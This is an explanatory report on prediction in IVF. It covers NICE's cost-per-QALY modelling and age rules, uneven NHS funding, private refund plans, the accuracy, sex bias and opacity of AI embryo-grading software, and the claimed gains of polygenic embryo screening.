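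The people who build these models also produce much of the evidence on them. David McLernon, who led the development of OPIS, is an author of all three outside tests. A fully independent check would be more convincing, although his involvement does not make the results wrong, and most of them are unflattering.

The committee saw no clear advantage in using the models to counsel patients, and decided not to recommend one for routine practice.

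### From predicted births to cost per QALY

NICE still had to decide how much IVF the NHS should offer. Its economists used prediction models to estimate how many extra births each cycle would produce. The economists compared seven strategies, from no IVF to a maximum of six cycles. In each strategy, they assumed that women who did not have a baby would keep trying naturally until age 45, which they treated as the end of reproductive life.

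NICE works through the example of a 40-year-old woman with unexplained infertility who has been trying to conceive for two years and has never been pregnant. The first step is to estimate her chance of having a baby, which OPIS estimates at about 14% from one full cycle. A full cycle means one egg collection and the transfer of all usable embryos, fresh and frozen, until one leads to a baby. OPIS was built on British registry data from 113,873 women and later updated with data from 91,035 more.

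The van Eekelen model, a newer Dutch formula with the same five inputs as Hunault's, estimates the chance of a birth without IVF. It gives her a 19% chance by age 45. One IVF cycle has a 14% chance of working. If it fails, she may still conceive naturally, although the economists assumed that 5% of women whose IVF failed never could. Her overall chance of a baby with one cycle is 28%, only 9 points higher than without IVF, because some of the women IVF helps would have had a baby anyway.

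The second step turns births into quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. An American study had scored life with infertility at 0.82, compared with 0.89 for women of reproductive age generally. NICE therefore credited a birth with 0.07 of a QALY for every remaining year of the mother's life. Over 45 years this would add up to about 3.2 QALYs, but NICE discounts future benefits by 3.5% a year, which roughly halves the total to 1.6. The sum excludes the child's own life, because NICE only counts benefits to people who exist when treatment starts. The main analysis also excludes the partner's happiness.

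The third step is to add up the costs. A full cycle costs the NHS £3,764, and the economists added the expected cost of twins and of complications from the hormones. They left out the routine cost of a single birth because the NHS pays for other births without assessing whether they are good value. The last column shows the extra cost of each additional cycle divided by the extra QALYs. NICE calculated these figures from unrounded numbers.

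| Maximum number of cycles at age 40 | Chance of a birth by 45 | Total cost | QALYs | Cost per extra QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | £26 | 0.29 | – |
| 1 | 28% | £3,700 | 0.44 | £23,797 |
| 2 | 36% | £6,856 | 0.56 | £26,494 |
| 3 | 41% | £9,649 | 0.65 | £30,504 |
| 4 | 46% | £12,165 | 0.72 | £34,605 |

At a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, she would get no IVF cycles. At £30,000 she would get two, because a third would exceed the threshold by £504 per QALY.

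### The age rules

The committee used both thresholds. It wanted treatment to cost less than £20,000 per QALY before going beyond the previous guideline, and accepted £30,000 for treatment that the old guideline already recommended. The resulting rules are in NICE's *Fertility problems* (2026):

- Under 40, the NHS should offer three full cycles, and doctors should consider up to three more if those fail.
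- At 40 or 41, it should offer one full cycle to women who have not had IVF before.
- From the 42nd birthday, it should offer none.

In England, couples with unexplained infertility must have tried to conceive for two years before they can start treatment. The 34-year-old in the Dutch examples above, who could start after 18 months, would have to wait another six months there.

For women under 40, the economic analysis supported more cycles than the guideline recommended. In unexplained infertility, all six cycles cost less than £20,000 per QALY up to the age of 37. The committee decided against offering all six, partly because of the cost to the NHS and partly because the data were limited. Of the 91,035 women in the newer registry data, only 249 had a sixth cycle. They were probably not typical, since many women stop treatment because their chances are poor. This makes later cycles look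 more successful than they would be if everyone continued.

For women of 40 and 41, the guideline sometimes offers more IVF than the analysis supports. At 41, IVF for unexplained infertility failed even the £30,000 test, although one cycle passed for women with blocked tubes and two for women who do not ovulate. The committee thought the evidence was too weak to take away a cycle that women of this age could already have. It did remove the cycle the previous guideline offered at 42. At that age, IVF passed the test only for women with severe endometriosis, and the committee attributed this to a model that gives every woman from 40 to 42 the same chance of success.

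### Whether one model can change the answer

The economists repeated the analysis with the two models behind the previous guideline, using Hunault for natural conception and IVF Predict, an older British formula, for treatment. Most women in their thirties with unexplained infertility still qualified for six cycles, but usually only at the threshold of £30,000 per QALY. Women aged 28 and under no longer qualified for any cycles.

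The reason is that the models predict different numbers of babies without treatment. For a woman of 28 who has been trying to conceive for two years, the Hunault model, run year by year to the end of her reproductive life, predicts a 75% chance of having a baby without treatment, while the van Eekelen formula predicts about 50%. The higher this chance, the fewer extra babies IVF can produce and the worse value it appears. The choice of formula therefore determines whether the analysis supports six cycles for this woman or none.

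NICE had reasons to prefer the van Eekelen model to Hunault's. It was designed to update a couple's chances as the months pass, while Hunault's predicts only a single year, and an earlier committee had already concluded that Hunault's was too optimistic for older women. But the van Eekelen model predicts pregnancies that reach 12 weeks, so it did not qualify for NICE's review, which covered only live births. NICE justified using it by arguing that about 95% of such pregnancies end in a birth. Van Eekelen and colleagues also advised against predictions beyond 32 menstrual cycles, but NICE extended them for up to 25 years.

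Other assumptions also matter much more with the older pair of models. If a birth is valued at 0.05 QALYs a year instead of 0.07, IVF fails the test at nearly every age. If a cycle costs £6,000, IVF passes only at age 34. With the preferred models, either change mostly lowers the upper age limit from 40 to 39.

### Good enough for policy but not for patients

There is a sound statistical case for treating the two uses differently, because a funding rule for all women under 40 can be based on the average chance, while a patient wants to know her own. Suppose a model gives each of 100 women a 30% chance of having a baby, and 30 of them do. The model is perfectly calibrated for the group, and a health service can budget from it. But if half of the women really had a 50% chance and half had 10%, the prediction would mislead every one of them, even though the total was right.

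This defence works only if the averages are reliable, and NICE's evidence on them was mixed. The economic analysis also depends on the difference between two predictions made from different groups of people. The committee warned that women referred for IVF may be less likely to conceive naturally than the couples whose data were used to build the van Eekelen model. If so, the analysis understates the benefit of IVF. It would overstate the benefit if it overestimated IVF success in later cycles, and nobody knows whether these errors cancel out. NICE also accepted that a QALY may be a poor measure of what a child means to someone who wants one.

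An age limit is itself a prediction model with a single input, so it still judges patients by a forecast. A woman of 42 with plenty of eggs may have better prospects than a woman of 39 with very few, but the rule allows the younger woman three cycles and the older one none. Age is useful as a criterion because it is easy to check and hard to dispute.

The guideline is least consistent on what to do after three failed cycles. It recommends that doctors discuss "the probability of success" before deciding on more cycles and take account of the woman's ovarian reserve, but it recommends no formula for calculating that probability. Doctors must rely on judgement, their clinic's own figures or one of the models that the committee declined to recommend. Using the models for policy is defensible, because NICE needed some estimate and tested how much its conclusions depended on it. It would have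 been more consistent to let doctors use the same models with patients, with a plain warning about their accuracy.

### What local boards pay for

NICE's fertility guideline is not binding on the 42 integrated care boards that plan and pay for NHS services in their areas. NICE has recommended three IVF cycles for women under 40 since 2004, but the Progress Educational Trust (PET), a charity that campaigns for better access to fertility treatment, reported in April 2026 that only two of the 42 boards complied with the guideline.

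NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2026) counts 27 boards that fund one cycle, eight that fund two and three that fund three, with four policies under review. The government's table *NHS-funded in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in England*, updated in September 2025, shows that North Central London pays for three cycles but not for transferring every embryo, so it is probably the third board in the three-cycle group. PET's tracker counted 29 boards funding one cycle, 19 of which funded only a partial cycle.

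For a 34-year-old with unexplained infertility, OPIS gives a 36% chance of a birth from one full cycle and 67% from up to three, if she continues after each failure. The local limit on cycles therefore affects her chance of a birth more than most of the medical factors in the formula.

Boards also add their own conditions. In the government's table, 30 of the 38 boards with a published policy refuse couples if either partner has a child, including from an earlier relationship. Three boards stop funding IVF at age 35, so a woman of 36 could get three full cycles in Newcastle and none in Oxford. Most boards require two partners who don't smoke and a BMI between 19 and 30, a lower upper limit than New Zealand's. Many female couples must pay for six rounds of artificial insemination before they qualify, and some for twelve.

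Money explains much of this. In February 2026, Cheshire and Merseyside cut its offer to one cycle, from the two or three that most of the area had funded, and expected to save £1.3 million a year. The board also said that a single policy would be fairer across the region. NICE estimates that funding three cycles everywhere would cost England an extra £9.7 million a year. This assumes that the number of NHS patients would not rise and that women offered three cycles would complete an average of 1.3. If every 34-year-old in the OPIS example continued until she had a baby or used up her three cycles, the average would be about 2.1. The actual cost could be much higher, especially if the offer attracted people who now pay privately or go without treatment.

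### Prognosis and refund plans in private clinics

Private clinics have a commercial reason to predict who will have a baby. Univfy, a Californian company, trains a separate machine-learning model on each clinic's past patients and uses it to produce personal reports on the chance of success. The models use factors such as age, BMI, hormone levels and diagnosis. Unlike the Hunault formula, they can detect combinations of factors that no one specified in advance.

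Some clinics use the prediction to decide who can buy a refund plan, in which the patient pays a fixed price for several cycles and gets some or all of it back if she does not have a baby. The seller in effect insures her against failure, so it loses money if it accepts too many patients with poor prospects.

Suppose a plan costs $30,000, covers up to three cycles that cost the clinic $15,000 each, and refunds the full price after three failures. A patient with a 50% chance per cycle will need 1.75 cycles on average, costing the clinic $26,250. She has a one in eight chance of a refund, which adds an expected $3,750, so the clinic breaks even. With a 60% chance per cycle, the clinic makes $4,680 on average, and with a 30% chance it loses $13,140. These invented figures show why a plan at a single price needs an eligibility threshold. The threshold protects the clinic's finances but excludes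 the patients who would most value a refund. Patients with the best prospects qualify easily, but would usually spend less by paying for one cycle at a time.

Being refused a refund plan does not bar a patient from IVF, although she may be unable to afford a second attempt without one. Clinics can also refuse treatment itself for reasons other than a poor prognosis. Ducharme reports that some clinics turn away patients in their fifties altogether, and that doctors may refuse younger patients because they fear complications.

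The best-known evidence for Univfy's approach comes from a paper whose authors included Univfy staff and doctors from clinics that use its products. *Machine learning center-specific models show improved IVF live birth predictions over US national registry-based model* (Nguyen et al., 2025) compared the two kinds of model on 4,635 patients at six American centres. The local models did better, and gave 23% of patients a chance of at least 50% when the national model had put them lower. Local data may well improve predictions, since clinics differ in their patients and their skill. But a clinic earns more when patients go ahead, so it loses less money by overestimating their chances than by giving an underestimate that puts them off. A refund plan partly corrects this, because the seller loses money when it overestimates patients' chances.

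## Embryo-grading software and the sex ratio at birth

When a patient has several blastocysts, the clinic has to choose which to transfer first, and many clinics now use software that scores each embryo's chance of implanting. The software isn't given the embryos' sex, but male embryos seem to develop slightly faster than female ones, so a score that gives higher marks to faster development can favour male embryos. Embryologists who grade by eye appear to have the same bias.

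### Grading by eye and by software

The usual manual grading method is the Gardner system. An embryologist looks at the blastocyst under a microscope and gives it a number for how far it has expanded and two letters from A to C, the first for the inner cell mass and the second for the outer layer (the trophectoderm). A blastocyst graded 4AA is well expanded and has the top grade for both.

Time-lapse incubators photograph each embryo every 10 to 15 minutes, so the laboratory can also see when its cells divided. KIDScore, made by the Swedish company Vitrolife, was an early tool that used these timings. An embryologist marks when certain events occur in the film, and a formula turns the times into a score. KIDScore D3 covers the first three days of development, and KIDScore D5 adds the blastocyst stage. Newer products use deep learning, in which a neural network finds useful patterns in the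 images by itself. Two of the best known are Fairtility's CHLOE and Vitrolife's iDAScore, which needs no manual input.

### How iDAScore learns

A team from Vitrolife, Aarhus University and the Australian company Harrison AI built the first version of iDAScore from the records of 18 clinics. *Robust and generalizable embryo selection based on artificial intelligence* (Berntsen, Rimestad and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The network receives 128 frames from each embryo's film, taken an hour apart, and turns them into a number between 0 and 1. Each embryo in the training data is labelled 1 if an ultrasound at about seven weeks showed a fetal heartbeat and 0 if it did not. The training program repeatedly compares the network's number with the label and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. The developers then rescale the output to run from 1.0 to 9.9.

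The objective is therefore a heartbeat at seven weeks, a fairly close proxy for a birth.

Most of the training labels came from embryologists' judgments rather than pregnancy outcomes. Clinics had transferred only 14,644 of the 115,832 embryos in the data, and 4,337 of those led to a heartbeat while 10,307 did not. They had discarded the other 101,188, nearly all because an embryologist judged them unfit. The developers labelled the discarded embryos as failures, though nobody knows what would have happened if a doctor had transferred them. If embryologists had wrongly rejected a certain kind of embryo, the software would have learned to reject it too.

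The developers had a good reason to include the discarded embryos. Lassen, Kragh and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of deep learning based embryo selection*, explain that a model trained only on transferred embryos is trained mostly on good ones and may score poor ones inaccurately. Such a model would work only if an embryologist first removed the unsuitable embryos. In the iDAScore experiments, adding discarded embryos to the training data did not significantly change how well the model ranked transferred embryos, but it improved the ranking of all embryos together.

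### Why the accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.67

Berntsen and colleagues tested the finished model on 17,249 embryos not used to develop it. The model's area under the curve (AUC), the share of success–failure pairs it ranked correctly, was 0.95 for all the embryos but only 0.67 for the 2,212 that clinics had transferred.

The two figures differ because they count different failures. Among all embryos, about 91% of the failures are discarded ones, many of which had visibly stopped developing or were developing badly. If the model ranks successes above failed transfers 67% of the time, it must rank them above discarded embryos about 98% of the time to reach the overall figure:

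0.91 × 0.98 + 0.09 × 0.67 ≈ 0.95

An embryologist can also tell most of these embryos apart. The discarded embryos count as failures only because an embryologist rejected them, so the 0.95 largely measures how well the software matches embryologists' past decisions.

The AUC of 0.67 is the better guide to how well the software handles the harder task clinics need help with, choosing between embryos that all look good. But it comes from comparing embryos from different patients, whereas a clinic has to rank embryos from the same patient. When the developers trained the model without one clinic's data and then tested it on that clinic, the AUC for transferred embryos ranged from 0.60 to 0.75. *Towards Automation in IVF*, an outside validation, found an AUC of 0.66 for live birth across 808 transfers of embryos with normal chromosomes. The software performed about as well as embryologists and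 was more consistent.

### The randomised trials

In retrospective studies, AI has often appeared to outperform people by a wide margin. Scientific American's *Can AI help improve the chances of a successful IVF pregnancy?* cites a 2023 review in which AI models predicted pregnancy with 81.5% accuracy and embryologists with 51%. Randomised trials have not found an advantage close to that size.

*Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024) reports the largest trial of deep learning for embryo selection. The researchers randomised 1,066 women at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. In one group, clinics transferred the embryo with the highest score from the iDAScore software. In the other, they chose the embryo using Gardner grades and a fixed order of priority. The trial aimed to show that the pregnancy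 rate with the software was no more than 5 percentage points below the rate with manual grading (non-inferiority).

In the trial, the clinical pregnancy rate was 46.5% with iDAScore and 48.2% with manual grading, a difference of −1.7 percentage points with an uncertainty range of −7.7 to 4.3. The researchers had agreed to accept a loss of up to 5 points, and the trial could not rule out a larger one. It did not show that the software was worse, either. Live births were also slightly less common with iDAScore, at 39.8% compared with 43.5%, but chance could explain that difference too. Vitrolife funded the trial, and its employees helped design it and write the report.

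A large benefit was unlikely because the two methods usually agreed. In the iDAScore group, they picked the same embryo for 66% of patients. If the software had raised the pregnancy rate by 6 points among the rest, the overall rate would have risen by only 2 points. Illingworth and colleagues estimate that a trial would need about 7,800 patients to settle the question.

The software's clear benefit was speed. In a smaller comparison covering 38 patients, choosing an embryo took an average of 21 seconds with the software and 208 seconds by hand.

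Two earlier trials, one of KIDScore and one of a similar day-three algorithm, found no difference in ongoing pregnancies. Scientific American also describes a 2024 trial of time-lapse imaging in Britain and Hong Kong. Among its nearly 1,600 participants, the live-birth rate was 33.7% with imaging and 33% without it.

The newest American evidence is for Alife Health's Embryo Predict, which scores still images of blastocysts and also takes account of the patient's age and the day of culture. The US medical device regulator, the FDA, cleared the product in May and reports that the company's LOTUS trial enrolled 444 patients at seven sites (FDA, 2026). In one group, embryologists graded the embryos themselves, then saw the software's score and could overrule it. The device-software firm Innolitics gives clinical pregnancy rates of 72.9% with the software and 68.0% without it, among 283 patients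 in the main analysis. If the two groups were about equal in size, the uncertainty range around that 4.9-point gain runs from roughly −6 to 16 points, so the result is encouraging but also compatible with no benefit.

A before-and-after comparison of about 1,200 patients found significantly more pregnancies after a clinic started using iDAScore. But other things can change at a clinic between one six-month period and the next, so randomised results are more reliable. Universitair Ziekenhuis Brussel's *Evaluation of a Fully Automated AI Tool for Embryo Ranking* should add to the randomised evidence. The trial began in December 2025, with a planned 1,325 participants who freeze all their embryos, and compares how many transfers they need to become pregnant.

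Grading cannot create good embryos. It can only change the order in which they are transferred. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* points out that a patient who keeps transferring frozen embryos will eventually use every viable one, so changing the order cannot change the total number of births. It can only reduce the time taken, the number of transfers and perhaps the number of miscarriages. But if a patient stops after one child, the order determines which child she has. A grading system can therefore change the sex ratio at birth without changing the birth rate.

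### The University College London study

A group at University College London directly compared the scores of male and female embryos whose sex was known from PGT-A. Software and embryologists had graded the same embryos by three methods: the Gardner system, KIDScore D3 and CHLOE EQ.

*Assessing Sex-Based Disparities in Embryo Selection Algorithms* (Popa, He and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the group's work presented at a conference, reported on 1,411 embryos. XY embryos tended to score higher on Gardner grades (p < 0.00001) and on KIDScore D3 (p = 0.018), while CHLOE EQ showed no significant difference (p = 0.21). The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the method scored both sexes alike, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the Gardner result and a fairly unlikely one for KIDScore.

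A difference can have a small *p*-value and still be small. Popa and colleagues called these differences "marginal", and the scores of the two sexes overlapped too much for anyone to use them to choose a boy or a girl. Most of the difference in Gardner scores came from the trophectoderm grade.

The later version, *Embryo selection tools in IVF can favour XY embryos*, covers 1,334 embryos and reaches the same conclusion about all three methods. Its simulations suggest that such biases could "modestly" skew the sex ratio at birth where IVF is common. It appears to still be a preprint.

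Even a small preference can matter because the clinic transfers only the top-ranked embryo. Suppose each patient has two embryos and the sexes are equally common. Half of the patients will have one embryo of each sex, and the grading can affect the sex of the first transfer only for them. If it puts the male embryo first in 54% of those pairs instead of 50%, the share of first transfers that are male rises from 50% to 52%.

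### Deep learning does not guarantee neutrality

The CHLOE result shows that a deep-learning score can be roughly neutral between the sexes, but iDAScore may not be. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Ability of an Objective and Time-Saving Blastocyst Scoring Model*, applied it to films of 6,291 blastocysts that a hospital in Wuhan had already transferred. Boys made up 48.2% of single babies born from the lowest-scoring quarter and 61.2% from the highest. An earlier Japanese study found a similar but smaller trend, from 43.7% to 52.2%, which was not statistically significant.

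The hospital had chosen the embryos by Gardner grade, so these figures show that high scores are associated with boys, but not what would happen if a clinic used iDAScore to choose embryos. In the *Nature Medicine* trial, which did use it that way, boys made up 53.5% of babies in the iDAScore group and 58.6% in the manual group. With only about 200 births in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial gives no reason to think that the software selects male embryos more often than embryologists do.

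A grading model can favor one sex even when sex is left out of its inputs, because the images contain clues to it. Scimex's *Can AI predict an embryo's sex before we can?* describes a 2026 model, trained on over 500 films, that predicted sex with 61% accuracy after the eight-cell stage. That is far too unreliable for choosing a child's sex, but it means a grading network can pick up features that are more common in one sex.

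### Why male embryos might score higher

The leading explanation is the second X chromosome. The X carries far more genes than the Y, and the cells of female embryos have to switch off one of their two copies. Helen O'Neill, one of the UCL researchers, told The Persistent that this extra work might slow female embryos down. Ma and colleagues cite evidence that female embryos use more glucose, and suggest that these embryos may also have fewer trophectoderm cells.

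Both effects would lower a female embryo's grade. The Gardner system grades the trophectoderm with its own letter, and Berntsen and colleagues found that the average iDAScore fell steadily the longer an embryo took to become a blastocyst. But no one has shown that X-inactivation causes the gap in scores, and O'Neill presents the explanation as a theory.

It is also unclear whether male embryos' higher scores are a mistake. Suppose a male embryo scores 9.4 and a female one 9.0. If both have a 50% chance of becoming a baby, the female embryo has a lower score because of a harmless difference in how fast it develops. If its chance is really 45%, the score is working as intended, and some patients would miss out on a pregnancy if the female embryo were put first. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to compare birth rates for male and female embryos with the same score, but the UCL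 abstracts compare only the scores.

### Fertilisation, culture and grading

An excess of boys after IVF could also arise before embryos are graded or after transfer. *The Effect of Assisted Reproductive Technologies on Human Sex Ratios* examined 5,811 embryos tested with PGT-A. Of the embryos from conventional IVF, 52.9% were male, compared with 50.8% of those from ICSI, in which sperm is injected into the egg. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the method of fertilisation may make no difference. If it does, clinics that use more ICSI will have a smaller share of boys whatever grading system they use.

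Growing embryos for five or six days before transfer may also favour males, because slower embryos are less likely to become blastocysts in time. Studies of babies born after blastocyst transfer find a high proportion of boys. Remembryo's *Study examines association with embryo quality and male to female sex ratio* describes 3,041 single births at a Chinese centre, with 124 boys for every 100 girls. But embryologists there had also graded the blastocysts, so culture and grading both contribute to that ratio.

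Pacific Fertility Center's *More Males After Blastocyst-Stage Transfers* describes a study in which the sexes were equally common among the blastocysts, and doctors transferred only embryos with normal chromosomes, without any requests for a particular sex. The babies were 296 boys and 239 girls. Culture alone cannot explain that result, because the blastocysts were balanced. Grading could have ranked male embryos higher, or female embryos could have failed more often after transfer. The second possibility has some support from mice, in which researchers have linked a male skew after IVF to faulty X-inactivation, according to The Scientist's *X Marks the Sex-Skewed Spot*.

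American birth records are poorly suited to detecting grading bias because many patients choose the embryo's sex themselves. In *Best quality vs. sex selection*, Gill, Whitehead and colleagues (2024) found that patients at one practice chose the sex in 45.5% of transfers when embryos of both sexes were available.

### What it could do to a national sex ratio

The Persistent cites a 2010 study in which 53% of IVF babies were boys. About 51.3% of babies are boys in a population with a normal ratio of 105.3 boys per 100 girls. If 9% of births follow IVF, as in Denmark, and 53% of those babies are boys, the national share of boys is

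0.91 × 51.3% + 0.09 × 53% = 51.45%

which is a ratio of 106.0. In the terms of the "share times shift" formula, *p* is 0.09 and *d* is 1.7 percentage points, so the share of boys rises by 0.15 of a point. In a country with 60,000 births a year, about 92 babies would be boys instead of girls.

The table gives the national sex ratio at birth for different shares of IVF births and different shares of boys among those births. The middle column uses the ratio from the Chinese centre, and the last uses the highest-scoring quarter in Wuhan.

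| Share of births from IVF | 53% boys | 55.4% boys | 61.2% boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% (United States) | 105.5 | 105.8 | 106.5 |
| 3.2% (Britain) | 105.6 | 105.9 | 106.7 |
| 9% (close to Denmark) | 106.0 | 106.9 | 109.2 |

The last column is an extreme case. A country would reach it only if every IVF patient had a baby from an embryo that scored as high as the top quarter in Wuhan, and if the link between score and sex were as strong everywhere as in Wuhan. The first column is more realistic but probably overstates the effect of grading, because fertilisation, culture and losses after transfer may account for part of the 1.7 points. If grading caused half of the 1.7 points, the ratio in the Danish example would be 105.7.

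None of the figures comes close to South Korea's 116.5 in 1990. A change of 0.15 of a point would also be hard to see in national statistics, because the share of boys among 60,000 births typically varies by about 0.2 of a point from year to year by chance. The skew would be easier to detect among the 5,400 IVF births, where a gap of 1.7 points is about two and a half times the usual random variation. A national IVF registry could therefore reveal it within a few years, but finding the cause would require records of how each clinic graded its embryos.

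### How widely clinics use the software

No public count of the clinics that use AI grading seems to exist. Femtech Insider reports that CHLOE has been used with tens of thousands of patients in Europe, Canada and the Asia-Pacific region. EMJ's *AI in Embryology Expanding Beyond Embryo Selection* (2026) reports that an Israeli embryologist presented a comparison of iDAScore with Gardner grades for more than 10,500 blastocysts at a European fertility conference in 2026. In that comparison, 70.7% of the blastocysts rated well on both.

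Adoption of embryo-grading software depends partly on who pays. *AI Embryo Selection Keeps Failing Its Trials. British Clinics Sell It Anyway* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) summarises Esca van Blarikom and Manuela Perrotta's comparison of Britain and the Netherlands. Dutch insurance covers the first three IVF cycles, and clinics may not charge insured patients for unproven extras. Most Dutch clinics are cautious about AI. Most British cycles are privately funded, and one group of clinics charges £995 a cycle for its own AI tool, based on retrospective studies by its own staff that found a marginal gain. The HFEA rates time-lapse imaging, with or without AI, as making no difference to patients' results.

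Charging patients for the software is hard to justify if its main proven benefit is saving an embryologist three minutes. A clinic could still have good reasons, such as consistency between staff, to buy the software at its own expense.

### Opaque scores, responsibility and consent

An embryologist can explain a Gardner grade by pointing to the cells, but a deep-learning score comes without a reason. Researchers can map which parts of an image most influenced the network, and they have found that iDAScore correlates strongly with manual grades, but neither the maps nor the correlation explains why one embryo got 9.1 and another 8.7. Afnan (2021) argues that clinics must use AI carefully and transparently, partly because the field "involves creating new people". Julian Koplin and fellow bioethicists at Monash University share the concern about transparency and add that patients may find the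 process dehumanising (Monash University's *Ethical concerns over AI choosing which embryos may be born*).

Opacity matters most when the software and the embryologist disagree, as they did for a third of patients in the iDAScore group of the *Nature Medicine* trial. The FDA's summary describes Embryo Predict's score as extra information for the embryologist, who makes the final choice and so bears the responsibility. But an embryologist who cannot see why a score is low has little basis for overruling it, and may find it safer to follow the software than to overrule it and have to defend a failed transfer. The manufacturer, which chose the training data and the objective, has no contact with the patient.

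The best defence of the software is that manual grading is also biased. In the UCL study, manual grading showed the clearest preference for male embryos. Embryologists also disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier grades, whereas iDAScore gives the same film the same score every time. Its makers can test a new version on thousands of embryos of known sex before releasing it, and correct it if necessary. Retraining every embryologist who uses the Gardner system would take far longer.

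This defence is a good reason to test the software, but not to assume that it is fair. ASRM warns that subjective labels and unbalanced data can distort a model, and iDAScore's training data include about 85,000 rejections by embryologists. If those embryologists rejected slower female embryos too readily, the software could have learned the same bias and would then apply it in every clinic that bought it. Manual grading has the same problem, since clinics around the world use the same Gardner criteria, but a bias in software is harder for clinic staff to notice.

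Patients can't give informed consent to AI grading if they think it has been shown to raise their chance of having a baby. Van Blarikom and Perrotta found that most of the British clinic websites they studied still displayed the regulator's older, more favourable rating of time-lapse imaging after the regulator had downgraded it. A clinic that explained the software fairly would tell patients that it predicts a heartbeat at seven weeks or a similar outcome, that trials have not shown more births, and that some grading methods slightly favour boys. The clinic should also tell them whether the company will keep the films, because companies build their next products from data on patients' embryos.

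Clinics can investigate sex bias themselves without waiting for the manufacturers. Any clinic that uses PGT-A already knows the sex of the embryos it tests, so it can compare the average scores of its XX and XY embryos without another biopsy.

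## Commercial polygenic screening of embryos

Polygenic embryo screening ranks embryos by the traits and diseases they may have as adults, whereas grading software ranks them by their chance of becoming a baby. Four American companies lead the market: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight. All four predict common diseases, and Nucleus and Herasight also predict height and intelligence. If the scores work as intended, choosing the top-scoring of five embryos instead of a random one should add a few IQ points on average, or cut the risk of a chosen disease by roughly a quarter to a half. Many patients will gain less because the top embryo often fails to become a baby.

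### What the companies sell

Genomic Prediction, which also trades as LifeView, began offering polygenic scores for embryos in 2019 and announced the first baby chosen with them in 2021. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a 2025 survey of the market by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the companies that followed. Orchid, which entered in 2023, sequences the embryo's whole genome, so it can also find mutations that neither parent carries. Nucleus, which had sold genetic tests to adults, began predicting traits in embryos in June 2025, and Herasight launched the next month.

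| Company | What it predicts | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Genomic Prediction | diseases | $3,250 for five embryos (2025) |
| Orchid | diseases, including those from new mutations | about $2,500 per embryo (2025) |
| Nucleus | diseases, IQ, height, BMI, eye and hair colour | about $6,000 for up to 20 embryos (2026) |
| Herasight | 17 diseases at launch, IQ, height, BMI | about $25,000 (2026) |

The Nucleus price comes from Komando (2026), *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*. The Herasight figure is less certain because it comes from the title of a podcast episode, *The $25,000 Embryo Audit*. These prices exclude the cost of IVF.

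Nucleus screens for the longest list of diseases and traits. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* puts the list at about 2,000 hereditary diseases plus the traits in the table. The company sells software, not laboratory work. Parents send it their embryos' DNA data, and the software reads more than 7 million positions in each genome and shows the scores on a dashboard. Nucleus does not recommend an embryo, according to TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics launches embryo IQ and disease screening* (2025), so parents must decide how to use the scores.

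Few people seem to have used polygenic screening so far, although the companies publish no full counts. TBPN Digest reports that Genomic Prediction has tested over 120,000 couples, but most probably had only the standard chromosome test. Capalbo and colleagues put the number of couples who had used the company's polygenic screening by 2024 in the "low hundreds". Herasight had screened "hundreds of embryos" by March 2026, according to EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)* (2026). If each couple had five embryos screened, that would be fewer than 200 couples.

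### How much the best of five embryos gains

The average benefit of choosing the embryo with the highest score, compared with picking one at random, is

gain = *E*(*n*) × √(*R*² / 2) × SD

*E*(*n*) is how many standard deviations the largest of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average. *R*² is the share of the variation between unrelated people that the score explains. SD is the trait's standard deviation, which is 15 points for IQ.

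The division by two is there because embryos from the same couple are siblings. A child's score is the average of its parents' scores plus or minus a random amount that depends on which half of each parent's DNA the child inherits. All the couple's embryos share the parental average, so they differ only in the random part. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* notes that the genetic variance among siblings is half that in the population.

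Suppose a couple has five embryos and a polygenic score that explains 10% of the variance in IQ. The variance of IQ is 15², or 225, so the score explains 22.5 of it among unrelated people and half that, 11.25, among siblings. The standard deviation of the embryos' predicted IQs is the square root of 11.25, or about 3.35 points. The highest of five draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring embryo's predicted IQ is on average about 3.9 points (1.16 × 3.35) above the average of the five.

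| Embryos | *E*(*n*) | Score explains 5% | 10% | 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 7.9 |

Extra embryos help less and less. Going from five to ten adds 1.3 points with the 10% score, and going from ten to twenty adds another 1.1, though getting the ten extra embryos might take several more egg collections.

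Karavani and colleagues made the first detailed estimate of this kind in 2019. They put the average gain at about 2.5 centimetres in height and 2.5 IQ points, and concluded that screening for such traits had limited use. The formula gives the same results for five embryos if the height score explains about 25% of the variance and the IQ score about 4%. They also checked real families with many grown children, and in most of them the child with the highest height score was not the tallest. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, from the same group, added in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (2021) that the accuracy of the score affects the gain more than the number of embryos does.

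### The IQ claims

Scores have improved since 2019, and the companies' claims have grown faster. Herasight advertised a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points from using its predictor, with 6 as the estimate for five embryos. In *A new polygenic score for intelligence*, an enthusiastic account of the company's validation study, Kirkegaard reports that the score explains 16% of the variance in cognitive ability in UK Biobank, a large British research database. By the formula, that gives a gain of 4.9 points with five embryos. A gain of 6 points would require a score that explains about 24%, and a gain of 9 would require both that stronger score and about 15 embryos. Herasight may be allowing for the Biobank's short and noisy cognitive tests, which make any score look weaker than it is. That adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the advertised gain depend on an estimate of how noisy the tests are.

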